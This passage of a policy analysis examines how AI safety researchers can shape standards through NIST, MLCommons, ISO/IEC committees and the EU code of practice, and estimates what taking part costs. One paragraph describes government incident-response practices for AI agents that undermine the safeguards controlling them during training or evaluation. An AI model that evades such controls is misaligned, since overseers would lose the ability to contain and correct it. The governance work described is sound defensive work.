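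Fort's example for SC 42, interpretability, is less convincing. NIST placed interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among the topics that need "significant foundational work" before anyone can standardise them. Terminology, which Fort also recommends for SC 42, is a safer choice because the committee has worked on it for years and NIST considers it ready to standardise.

### What the American and British institutes have done

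Fort wrote in 2024 that the institutes had done fairly little on standards. Roberts and Ziosi reached a similar conclusion the next year. Unlike MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, the institutes appeared to have weak ties to standards bodies, even though they were developing specifications for testing models.

The American institute has since changed its name twice. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order directed agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

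Despite both of the centre's names, the March 2026 slides show that NIST's main link to standards bodies is another part of the agency, the Information Technology Laboratory. NIST listed 15 international projects or series to which it contributes, nearly all in SC 42. It edits a planned standard for reporting AI incidents and contributes to a series on testing AI, two parts of which deal with red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). So the Oxford finding may hold for the American institute even though its parent agency is among the more active participants.

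This could work much like Cihon's standards monitors. The laboratory's staff know the committees, while the centre's staff know how frontier models behave under test. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models with reduced safeguards. A member of the laboratory could ask these evaluators to check a clause on red-teaming without sending them to every meeting. According to NIST's slides, the two groups work together, but the slides don't specify how often the centre's evaluators comment on an SC 42 draft.

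The centre has mostly written guidance of its own. In January 2026 it released a draft on automated benchmark tests for language models and took comments until 31 March. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the centre advised evaluators to begin by recording what they want to measure and how they will use the results. It also warned that automated benchmarks work poorly for tasks that are subjective or involve people. The centre has also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to help agents work together securely.

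Its work from late 2026 is closer to safety researchers' concerns. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the centre wrote with two security agencies. They apply when an AI agent, without instruction, undermines the rules or safeguards meant to control it during training or evaluation. Under these practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down the unwanted behaviour, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work and notify the government. Outside organisations had some part in the text, since members of a consortium task group on agents commented on it.

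On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do something, such as carry out a cyberattack. Safety researchers have worked on measuring this for years, and many could comment usefully without learning committee procedure.

None of these documents is a formal standard. A company can ignore them, and other countries had no vote on their contents. The documents could still be used to draft a standard, as a zero draft can, but somebody would have to take them to a committee. The centre can publish them far sooner than SC 42 could, which matters for a subject like agents escaping control during tests.

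Staff at government institutes are still subject to politics. Fort expected the institutes to represent the public interest, but their governments decide what that means. NIST's current strategy supports an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary" approach to standards and includes American dominance in AI among its stated aims. An evaluator who wanted a strict international safety requirement might have trouble getting the agency to adopt that position, much as a researcher might at a company with a long internal review.

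The UK's AI Security Institute, which took that name in February 2025, has also worked largely outside the formal bodies. Roberts and Ziosi cite its 2025 benchmarks among the documents that often function like standards, and note that such institutes work more closely with AI companies than the traditional bodies do. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads the government's work on digital standards and supports the AI Standards Hub. The department therefore already has evaluators and a working relationship with BSI, and could nominate some of those evaluators to the British mirror committee without creating a new organisation.

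## MLCommons: benchmarks written outside and cited in ISO standards

The least time-consuming route into standards that Cihon described in 2019 is for researchers to write benchmarks as usual and let someone take them to a committee afterwards. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing AI systems. The clearest recent example of this route is MLCommons, an engineering consortium that says two SC 42 documents on AI testing cite its benchmarks.

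### Who builds the benchmarks

MLCommons has more than 125 member organisations and is best known for MLPerf, which measures how quickly computers can train and run AI models. It released its safety benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024. AILuminate mainly measures how readily a language model gives hazardous answers to malicious or vulnerable users, across twelve categories of hazard, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). It isn't designed to test, for example, whether an AI agent would break out of its test environment.

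The working group behind AILuminate began in November 2023. MLCommons counted over 90 participants from 40 organisations at the North American kick-off meeting the next month. They worked in three streams (stakeholder engagement, the testing platform, and the tests themselves) with help from a dedicated engineering team. They built on HELM, Stanford's framework for evaluating language models. The launch speakers that MLCommons lists came from Meta, Nvidia, UL Research Institutes, Veritech and Reins AI. The paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) has more than twenty co-authors, including Fazl Barez, who works on AI safety at Oxford.

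Safety researchers did take part, but the first version of the benchmark required about 13 months and a team of engineers, so it was more than a by-product of ordinary research. Some of the people who worked on it also work for companies whose models it can test.

### How the citations came about

SC 42 approved MLCommons as a category A liaison in October 2024, two months before AILuminate came out. The committee also chose five people from Canada, Japan, Luxembourg and the United States to represent it at MLCommons (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024).

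At the same meeting, SC 42 created the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. Part 2 is an overview, and part 3 covers verification and validation, or checking that a system meets its specification and its users' needs. Part 3 had already started under another number, and SC 42 supported giving it nine more months. MLCommons therefore can't have proposed part 3 in its role as a liaison. It joined a project that experts from the national bodies were already working on.

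MLCommons had little time to influence the text of part 2. ISO/IEC opened the final vote on it on 9 June 2025, eight months after SC 42 approved the liaison (ISO/IEC, 2025). In an undated post, written a month after an SC 42 meeting in Sydney, MLCommons announced that parts 2 and 3 had both reached the publication stage and that they cited its benchmarks "as examples of standardized testing methodologies". The announcement looks premature for part 3, because ISO/IEC had referred the final draft back to the committee by the end of October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) and then issued a second one (ISO/IEC, 2026).

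A joint working group did the drafting, with Adam Leon Smith of the United Kingdom as convenor. MLCommons calls itself a technical contributor, and the leaders of its safety working group describe the ISO work as something their group is doing. But the post doesn't identify who attended or who put the references into the drafts. It repeats the saying that "standards are made by those in the room", so MLCommons evidently doesn't expect a standard to include a benchmark just because the benchmark is good.

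Some benchmarks may be cited in ISO standards even though the organizations behind them have no liaison with SC 42. The list of abbreviations in the part 3 draft includes Stanford's HELM and EEMBC, a consortium that writes benchmarks for small processors, so the text presumably mentions both. Neither Stanford nor EEMBC is on ISO's June 2026 list of liaisons to SC 42. Their staff could sit on a national committee, but a committee member who knows the field can also cite a useful public benchmark without their involvement. If that happened with HELM, it supports Cihon's idea better than the MLCommons case does, because HELM's authors would have spent no time on the committee.

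### What the citations require

MLCommons doesn't specify which of its benchmarks the two documents cite. The part 3 draft also refers to a consortium for processor benchmarks, so its MLCommons citation could be to MLPerf and have little to do with safety.

No company has to run the benchmark, whichever one it is. ISO/IEC documents list "normative references", the outside documents whose content readers must follow to comply. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists only two, which cover test processes and test documentation for software in general. The part 3 draft also lists two, on AI terminology and on evaluating the quality of AI systems. MLCommons is on neither list. The part 3 draft covers benchmarking in an annex of about two pages that is "informative", meaning it contains no requirements. A company could comply with both documents using its own benchmark.

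This kind of citation also lacks the legal effect of a citation in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC (2025) published part 2 as a technical specification, which ISO uses when experts have not yet reached full technical consensus.

A mention in an ISO document may still bring in users, because it gives testers some reason to try the benchmark. In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, that is meant to connect high-level standards with measured performance. MLCommons is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001. The guide could matter more than the testing series, since AI companies already seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001. If auditors came to expect AILuminate results as evidence, those companies would find the benchmark hard to avoid, even though no committee had required it.

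### Getting a whole specification adopted

An outside organisation that wants its own text to become the standard can use JTC 1's vote on finished specifications, known as the Publicly Available Specification (PAS) procedure. It must first apply to JTC 1 for recognition as a PAS submitter. Cihon suggested that the Partnership on AI could do this with standards of its own. (Confusingly, ISO also uses the name for the temporary documents that come out of its lighter adoption process.)

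The procedure saves time by skipping the working group, where experts from other countries would normally review the text line by line. Roberts and Ziosi warn that PAS and a similar fast-track procedure risk corporate capture because the text gets less rigorous scrutiny. They add that both procedures are still slow compared with AI development.

National bodies can vote no, which gives them some protection. That protection is weaker if the submitter's own experts sit on the national committees, as Microsoft's did when ISO considered Open XML. But Cihon notes that a consortium of smaller companies had got another open standard through ISO before Microsoft's attempt.

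Cihon's three main precedents are the programming language C and the file formats PDF and Open XML. Each specification itself became an ISO standard. All three are what Cihon calls network standards, so people had good reason to use them. By contrast, a company that scores poorly on a safety benchmark can usually leave the score out of its publicity. The precedents are good evidence that ISO will accept outside work, but poor evidence that companies would use a safety specification that ISO had adopted.

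Because MLCommons keeps its benchmarks outside ISO, it can change them at any time. This is an advantage because an ISO standard can go five years before its first review, and a published set of safety questions could become useless much sooner, particularly if developers trained their models on it.

The disadvantage is that the national bodies have no say in changes to the benchmark. Under PAS they vote on a fixed text. When they approve a document that cites a benchmark, they aren't voting on the benchmark, and its owner could rewrite it the following week. The worry about scrutiny is therefore greater for a cited benchmark than for a PAS submission. The weaker scrutiny does little harm while the citation is only an example, but it would be a serious problem if a standard required a particular score.

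### Settled questions and fast-moving ones

Roberts and Ziosi argue for this kind of arrangement. They want standards bodies to handle "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is well established, and to leave "leading-edge" technical detail to partners that work faster. A standard would then set out how a company should organise the work of evaluating its model, and a body such as MLCommons would supply the tests.

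Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives and reject both. The first is for new organisations to replace the traditional standards bodies, as happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force's standards were adopted instead of ISO's. But those were network standards, and companies have much less reason to cooperate on strong safety standards without outside pressure. ISO can supply some of that pressure through its existing relationships with governments and its established certification schemes. The second is for ISO to make more use of PAS and the fast track. Roberts and Ziosi think this could weaken the consensus procedure that ISO is respected for, and that ISO would still be slower than a consortium.

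MLCommons argues for the same division of labour, and stands to gain from it. It draws an analogy with the New Car Assessment Program, which tests cars and publishes star ratings. MLCommons says that five-star cars went from almost none of one large market to over 86 per cent of it. If the ratings caused this, an outside test can change an industry without being part of an ISO standard. But the change took several decades, and AI developers will probably release their next models much sooner than that.

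The dates here support Roberts and Ziosi's point about speed. MLCommons released AILuminate about 13 months after forming a working group. Part 3 of the testing series already needed more time in October 2024 and was on its second final draft in 2026.

Part 8 of the series is harder to fit into their scheme because it covers benchmarking and red-teaming for generative AI, where methods are far from settled. Singapore proposed it, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), and it builds on testing tools the Singapore government had already developed. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed it as an early-stage project with a working draft. The planned text includes methods for interpreting results and advice on documenting them. If the drafters keep to such general matters and leave the test questions to others, much as Roberts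 and Ziosi recommend, the document could last for years.

MLCommons is also contributing to part 8, which it describes as covering what makes a benchmark useful. It would therefore be helping to write the criteria for a good benchmark while publishing its own benchmarks. The committee would want its advice because of that experience, but the other members should check that the criteria don't simply describe AILuminate.

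The problem with the scheme is that some technical details are also moral choices, such as which hazards a benchmark covers and how many hazardous answers are too many. Many of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed doubted that standards bodies could deal with questions of value, but a consortium that includes AI companies isn't obviously better placed to do so. Their case study was about fairness in language models, and they don't present it as representative of AI governance. Their division of labour makes sense for test questions, which need frequent changes, but much less for pass marks, because companies that sell AI models shouldn't decide among themselves what score is safe enough.

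In his 2022 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cihon suggested regularly surveying experts on how mature each proposed safety practice is and which should become standards first. A committee could use the results to separate settled questions from open ones and to decide what to write itself and what to leave to a partner.

### A standards body for AI safety

In the same comment, Cihon doubted that standards could have much influence on the leading organisations in a field. He thought this was an obvious but not insurmountable difficulty for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. If he is right, a standard that recommends benchmarks will influence a bank deploying its first chatbot more than the developer of the most capable model.

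This led him to think that a standards body devoted to AI safety could make sense, with members from organisations concerned about alignment. He named the Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, as a possible vehicle. It offers groups a ready-made legal structure for writing specifications together and is a recognised PAS submitter. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became an ISO/IEC standard through it in 2021. A safety body set up this way could write its specifications among people who care about the problem and then seek international approval.

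A body like that could move faster than SC 42 and would be less likely to water down its texts. But the companies whose practices most need to improve don't share its concerns and could ignore it. It would also add to the number of standards-like documents, which the Oxford interviewees already found overwhelming. If it used PAS, it would face the same objection about scrutiny as any company.

No such body appears to have existed by late 2026. The Frontier Model Forum is the closest in subject, but it doesn't run its own formal consensus procedure. The American project on frontier AI risk management, INCITS project 594, belongs to an existing committee.

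Outsiders can join MLCommons' working group and help write its tests, though MLCommons isn't a safety standards body either. It asks people to point out what it should be measuring but isn't, and they can do this without going through the formal ISO process. A researcher who thinks AILuminate misses an important hazard could tell MLCommons now, and MLCommons could then raise it with SC 42.

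## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Several safety researchers wrote the text of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI themselves, outside any standards body. Someone who suggests a missing hazard to MLCommons, by contrast, depends on other people to use the idea.

The code covers models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which fall outside JTC 21's current standards for high-risk systems. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The European Commission's AI Office had to arrange a code explaining how companies could meet these duties.

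According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The Commission published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. It published the final version on 10 July 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*), about ten weeks after the legal deadline but three weeks before the duties began to apply. The process took a little over nine months, while JTC 21 took more than three years to get from the Commission's request to its first cited standard.

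### Thirteen unpaid chairs

The AI Office divided the participants into four working groups and appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to lead them and write the drafts. In its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), it asked for academics and other independent experts who knew the subject and could handle a large volume of comments. They could not have any financial or other interest that might affect their independence, and had to declare any interests related to the code. The Office also wanted a balance of gender and nationality.

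One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the chapter on safety and security. IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the Commission's biographies of the nine people who led those three groups. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical measures against risk. His vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the UK's AI Safety Institute. Matthias Samwald, who studies how to make AI systems safe and reliable, chaired the group on risk assessment. His vice-chair Alexander Zacherl had helped build that institute's research team.

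Two of the others had already written about standards. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, had co-written the 2022 post that asked safety researchers to consider joining standards bodies. Marta Ziosi, another of Samwald's vice-chairs, had interviewed standards experts for the Oxford study. The governance group's chair, Marietje Schaake, was a former member of the European Parliament, and its other vice-chair, Anka Reuel, worked on technical AI governance. Most of the nine therefore specialised in the safety or governance of advanced AI, although fewer were technical safety researchers.

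The Commission applied a strict conflict-of-interest rule to the people writing the code, although it opposes such a rule for JTC 21. Company experts contributed as participants, so a safety researcher employed by an AI company could comment on the drafts but not write them.

The chairs and participants were unpaid. The AI Office told applicants for the chair positions to expect "weekly time commitments and intensive working periods" from September 2024 to April 2025, but it did not estimate the hours, and the work ran more than two months longer than planned. No chair appears to have published a count of hours worked, but the chairs wrote in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they had not had enough time to produce detailed proposals.

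The chairs also had little time in the next round. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft and had three weeks between the comment deadline and the publication of the second draft. At ten minutes per submission, one person would have needed 59 hours to read them all, before any rewriting. The chairs could divide the reading between the groups, and contractors helped them, but this was a lot of work for volunteers with other jobs.

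### How a comment reached a draft

Academics and independent experts could take part in drafting the code as individuals and did not need a base in the EU, so a safety researcher at an American university could apply. Researchers had to apply by 25 August 2024 and prove some expertise, for instance with publications. Civil society organisations had to be established in the EU and represent a wider group. All the meetings were online. Unlike most members of JTC 21, researchers did not have to join a national committee or pay its fee.

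Participants received the first draft in mid-November and had two weeks to comment through an online form. The working groups also met during that period. The chairs then used the feedback to write a new draft, and participants could comment again. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft, and 336 on the second. Participants could comment on the third draft until 30 March 2025, after which the chairs prepared the final version without publishing another draft.

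The participants never voted. The AI Office said that the final code should reflect their submissions "as far as possible", whereas ISO/IEC rules require a committee to respond to every comment. A researcher with a good argument therefore needed to convince only a few chairs, who were likely to understand it, but had no formal way to object if the chairs ignored it.

Outsiders can read all three drafts and the final text, which they can't do with JTC 21's work, but they can't easily tell whose comment changed a sentence. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by the Partnership on AI, describes the group's contribution as significant, but other participants may have raised the same points. The Commission named the chairs, while the call said only that it "might" publish the names of participants. Someone later asked the AI Office, in a request posted on AsktheEU, for a list of the researchers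 and experts who had made submissions. Without that list, nobody outside the Office can count the safety researchers among the 1,000 participants.

### Separate workshops for the companies

Companies that provide general-purpose models could also meet the chairs in separate workshops. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that these companies were the code's main addressees. Such workshops have some merit, because drafters need to know whether a company can carry out a proposed test and how much it would cost. The AI Office promised to share the minutes with all participants.

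In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl argued that the workshops gave the companies a structural advantage. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invited organisations. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops, and the groups' sources said they never received the minutes.

In ordinary meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand on an online platform, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves, and the deadline to apply for a speaking slot could pass before they had seen the document under discussion. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, however, participants could speak, question the chairs and answer polls.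 Both accounts can be true if only a few people got a speaking slot. Civil society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and the digital rights group Article 19 recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and told Euronews that all participants had equal chances to contribute and used "the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His claim is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call, which promised providers workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". The Commission could more plausibly have defended the extra access as justified. Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, saw this access as a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all.

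The campaigners' best evidence of corporate influence concerns discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for this to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. The timing suggests that the lobbying worked, but the chairs may also have had a legal reason. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can also discriminate. Nuclear risks and loss of human oversight were on the mandatory list, so people concerned with extreme risks fared better here than civil rights groups.

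The campaigners also objected to the consortium the AI Office had hired, which consisted of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. The campaigners' sources said the consortium reviewed or summarised written comments, so it could affect what the chairs noticed. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. In June 2025 the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about these ties (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The ties are a reason for concern, but the groups did not identify a comment that the consortium had distorted or left out.

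Complaints about access continued after the third draft. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access as the work neared its end. By then the other participants had no further draft to comment on.

The companies could also refuse to sign the code, which gave them leverage regardless of how seats were allocated. One civil society representative said that without their signatures the code would be "a massive waste of resources". Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process, while other groups stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them.

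### Outside testing, from draft to draft

A company that tests its own model has an interest in passing it, so many safety researchers want outsiders to run tests as well. Under Measure 17 of the first draft, companies would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of a model with systemic risk, for example by the AI Office or a suitable third party. After release, they would let independent researchers study the model, which could include giving them access and resources and assuring them that the company would not retaliate against legitimate work.

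The chairs left several questions open in that draft, including who counts as a suitable evaluator and when outside testing is unnecessary. They also asked how the code should allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry.

By early 2025, companies were complaining in submissions that evaluators would be able to ask for ample time, engineering help and computing power, with few limits on their access to the model. Companies also argued that the Act lets them choose between internal and external testing, and that there were few qualified evaluators to hire. But Miles Brundage, who had previously led policy research at OpenAI, judged in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could mostly comply with even the most intensive requirements.

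In the third draft, the chairs narrowed the requirement for third-party evaluations, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). They also dropped the key performance indicators, the specific measures meant to show whether a company had kept a commitment. The changes gave companies more freedom in how they met the code's aims, but left outsiders without a fixed measure for proving that a company had fallen short.

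The final code kept the requirement. Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter obliges signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A company can do without them if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

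Researchers kept the requirement for external testing, which is a considerable gain because the Act itself leaves open whether testing is internal or external. In exchange, they accepted two exceptions. The first relies on a comparison that the company makes itself, at least initially, and the second could excuse many companies while evaluators are scarce. The drafts don't show how much the chairs' expertise affected the result, but people who understood model evaluations wrote each version, and the requirement survived industry pressure.

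### What signing means in law

The code is voluntary and, unlike a cited harmonised standard, does not give companies a presumption of conformity. Companies may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but the chairs wrote in the first draft that following it would not be conclusive evidence. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance to the Commission in some other way, which could take more time and effort, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

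The Commission can strengthen the code by giving it "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act. If the code had been inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. A member of the European Parliament has since complained about possible discrepancies between the code and the Act, and the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more clarity, as reported in *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the code requires less than the Act in places, a signatory could follow the code and still break the law.

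The day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. The European Commission (2025) keeps a public list of signatories. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code therefore reached most of the leading Western developers, which Cihon had thought standards would struggle to do. However, a signature alone does not show that a company changed its practices.

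### A bridge to formal standards

In the first draft, the chairs described the code as a "bridge" until the EU adopts harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute expects those standards in August 2027 or later. Pouget and colleagues note that the Commission may ask for standards on parts of the Act that JTC 21's existing request doesn't cover. It is unclear whether any standards committee had begun to use the code's text by 2026.

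If the Commission makes such a request, the committee could use the code much as SC 42 could use one of NIST's zero drafts. The safety researchers who wrote it would be obvious people to ask for help, since they know why each exception is there. But they would be in a much weaker position than before, because JTC 21's present rules would require them to join through a national committee, keep the drafts confidential and agree on the wording with other experts, including employees of the companies that had lobbied against parts of the code.

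## What taking part costs a researcher, case by case

The chairs of the EU code of practice left no count of the hours they worked, and the other five cases also lack one. In the table, "one account" marks a figure that comes from a single person, and "no data" means that nobody appears to have published a figure.

| Way of taking part | Researcher hours | Cash cost and who pays | Time before a newcomer is effective | Best evidence of effect |
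|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company standards staff | No data | $171,000 to $280,000 a year for one OpenAI post; the company pays | Over 18 months (one account), but only once per monitor | No public record of a changed clause |
| JTC 21, the EU's AI standards committee | About 5 a week for civil society experts in standards bodies generally (one account) | National committee fee and travel; the employer or the expert usually pays | 9 months to get the documents (one account), over 18 to be comfortable (one account) | Members stopped ISO/IEC 42001 from becoming the quality management standard as it stood, though the Commission also found it unsuitable |
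| Funded independent experts | No data; volunteers can give a few evenings | $200,000 grant recommended for AI Standards Lab; a funder pays | No data | Nobody has traced a sentence in a standard to the Lab |
| US government channels | No data; a comment can be one email | Nothing for a comment | None for a comment | Three of four recommendations by Barrett's group match NIST's framework in subject; cause unproven |
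| MLCommons benchmarks | No data; over 90 people at the kick-off, 13 months to the first release | No data | No data | MLCommons says two ISO/IEC documents cite its benchmarks, as examples only |
| EU code of practice | No data; weekly work for over nine months for the chairs | No fee and no travel; chairs and participants gave their time unpaid | None for participants, who had two weeks to comment on the first draft | External testing stayed in the final text, with two exceptions |

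The clearest evidence that taking part had an effect comes from JTC 21 and the EU code, where people gave months of work. This may be because influence takes time, or because campaign groups investigated both processes. Nobody has looked as closely at a company's standards staff or at AI Standards Lab, so the other routes may have had effects that nobody has noticed.

### Fees and travel

Fees are small compared with the cost of researchers' time. In 2024 INCITS, which runs the American mirror committee for SC 42, charged $2,275 a year for membership of a technical committee, including access to the matching international work. The 2008 fee was $1,200, after an increase (INCITS 2007). According to INCITS's *Membership Info*, one fee covers an organisation's principal representative and any number of alternates, so a safety institute pays the same for six researchers as for one.

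Some INCITS committees charge more. In 2026 the committee on digital product passports, which are electronic records about a product, charged companies with revenue above $10 million a fee of $8,500, according to INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees*. At least one other category of member paid $2,500, and any organisation could ask INCITS in writing to waive all or part of the fee. If the AI committee allows waivers on the same terms, a small non-profit should ask for one before giving up on joining.

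A seat on INCITS's Executive Board costs much more, but a researcher who only wants to work on AI drafts doesn't need one. In 2024 INCITS charged $46,000 to companies with revenue above $25 million a year and $11,100 to smaller ones. NIST committed about $50,800 for 2026, according to Federal Compass' *INCITS 2026 Annual Standards Organization Membership*. That amount also covers a voluntary contribution to a JTC 1 plenary in the United States, according to a copy of the purchase notice on SamSearch.

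In Europe the fee depends on the national committee. Membership of Luxembourg's AI committee gives access to both JTC 21 and SC 42, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from ILNAS, the national standards body.

Organisations may spend time applying for liaison status and still not get it. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* quotes a 2025 report from a forum set up by the European Commission, which found that some ISO and IEC committees had turned down ETUC and the organisation for small businesses. SC 42 did admit ETUC. An earlier report from the same forum named lack of funding as one root cause of weak European participation in international bodies.

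Travel costs are harder to estimate. SC 42 has met in Sydney and JTC 21 in Copenhagen, but working groups can do much of their drafting online, so a researcher who stays in one group may travel very little.

### Hours measured in another field

The best count of hours comes from risk management. In *Who influences standardisation processes?*, Ingvarson (2025) describes joining committees and groups at ISO, CEN and two Swedish standards bodies as an ordinary expert, telling the other members he was also studying them, and taking notes after each session. He spent about 300 hours in almost 100 activities between September 2020 and December 2023, or around seven and a half hours a month. Everything took place online because of the pandemic, so he could join more groups than if he had needed to travel.

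He counted contributions in one ISO task group, which was deciding whether ISO 31000, the main international standard on risk management, needed revising. Its 38 recorded meetings lasted about an hour and a half each, and on average 22 people attended. Someone who attended every meeting would have spent about 60 hours in them over almost three years, or less than half an hour a week.

That figure is a minimum, because it leaves out the subgroups and the time members spent preparing documents between meetings. The group was also only considering a revision, whereas the drafters of JTC 21's risk management standard had 1,300 comments to answer. Five hours a week, which civil society experts reportedly struggle to find for AI standards, comes to 230 hours over a year of 46 working weeks, and both figures could be right for the people they describe.

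An older estimate, from ISO's own magazine, ISO Focus+ (2010), put a company's cost of helping to develop an international standard at about CHF 10,000. Participants spend their time writing, reading, commenting, travelling, and in meetings and "long discussions" inside and outside the company. If an expert's time cost CHF 100 an hour, that sum would cover 100 hours, with nothing left for travel. The article was arguing that the benefits far outweigh the cost, so the estimate is probably low for a contested subject like AI.

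Attending the meetings is also only part of the work. Of the 49 people Ingvarson counted in the task group, ten made 72 per cent of the contributions and five made 46 per cent. Another 17 had signed up and never came. Fluent English speakers spoke or wrote in the chat an average of 2.4 times per meeting, against 1.0 for the others, a difference too large to put down to chance. Talking a lot isn't the same as changing the text, but Ingvarson also saw that members paid more attention to opinions given in person than to those sent in. A researcher who budgets only for the meetings will probably be among the 39 people who made the remaining 28 per cent of contributions.

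### Work that earns no citations

A finished standard normally carries the committee's name, and JTC 21's experts can't publish the drafts they worked on. A researcher applying for a university post can therefore list their committee seat but will have trouble showing what they contributed. Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, encountered the same secrecy as outsiders when the people they asked about AI standards would talk freely only off the record.

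ISO advertises committee work as a "career boost" that brings recognition as an industry expert. That may well be true for a consultant or a company engineer. In a survey of IT standards experts in Luxembourg, available from Portail Qualité, those from small companies cared more about visibility and recognition than the other main group. Almost all the experts complained of administrative burdens and limited operational support. An academic on a short contract has the same paperwork but gets little credit for it from a hiring panel that counts publications.

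Roberts and Ziosi want citation-like credit for academics, along with small, continuing grants, but they don't say how the credit would work. The simplest version would be a public list of contributors, published with each standard and limited to those who agree to be named. That list would credit silent members as much as drafters, though. Counting accepted sentences would be fairer to drafters but would give no credit to a researcher who spent a month getting a bad clause deleted, which may be the most useful thing a safety expert does in a standards body.

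Researchers can avoid much of the problem by working outside the formal committees. AILuminate, AI Standards Lab's catalogue and the EU code all have publicly named authors. The harm to careers is therefore greatest in the formal committees, particularly for junior researchers, who most need publications.

### A rule for deciding

Taking part is worth it if the expected benefit is larger than the cost:

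p × a × V > h × r + c

Here p is the chance that the researcher changes the text, a is the chance that organisations adopt the changed text, and V is the value of the change if they do. h is the number of hours the researcher spends, r is the value of an hour of research, and c is the cash cost. V, r and c have to be in the same unit, such as dollars. A researcher who works on several clauses adds up the benefits from each.

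In an illustrative case with invented values, a research hour is worth $150, and a committee seat takes 230 hours a year plus the American fee of $2,275, so the seat costs $36,775. If the seat gives the researcher a 10 per cent chance of changing a clause, and the text then has a 50 per cent chance of adoption, the change must be worth more than $735,500 to justify the seat. A written comment that takes six hours costs $900. Even with only a 1 per cent chance of changing the clause, and the same 50 per cent chance of adoption, the comment is justified if the change is worth more than $180,000.

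So for a change worth $500,000, the researcher should write the comment and stay off the committee. For one worth $2 million, either is worthwhile, but the committee seat has the larger net benefit, $63,225 compared with $9,100 for the comment. A researcher with only a few spare hours should still write the comment, but a seat can be the better use of a year if the clause matters enough.

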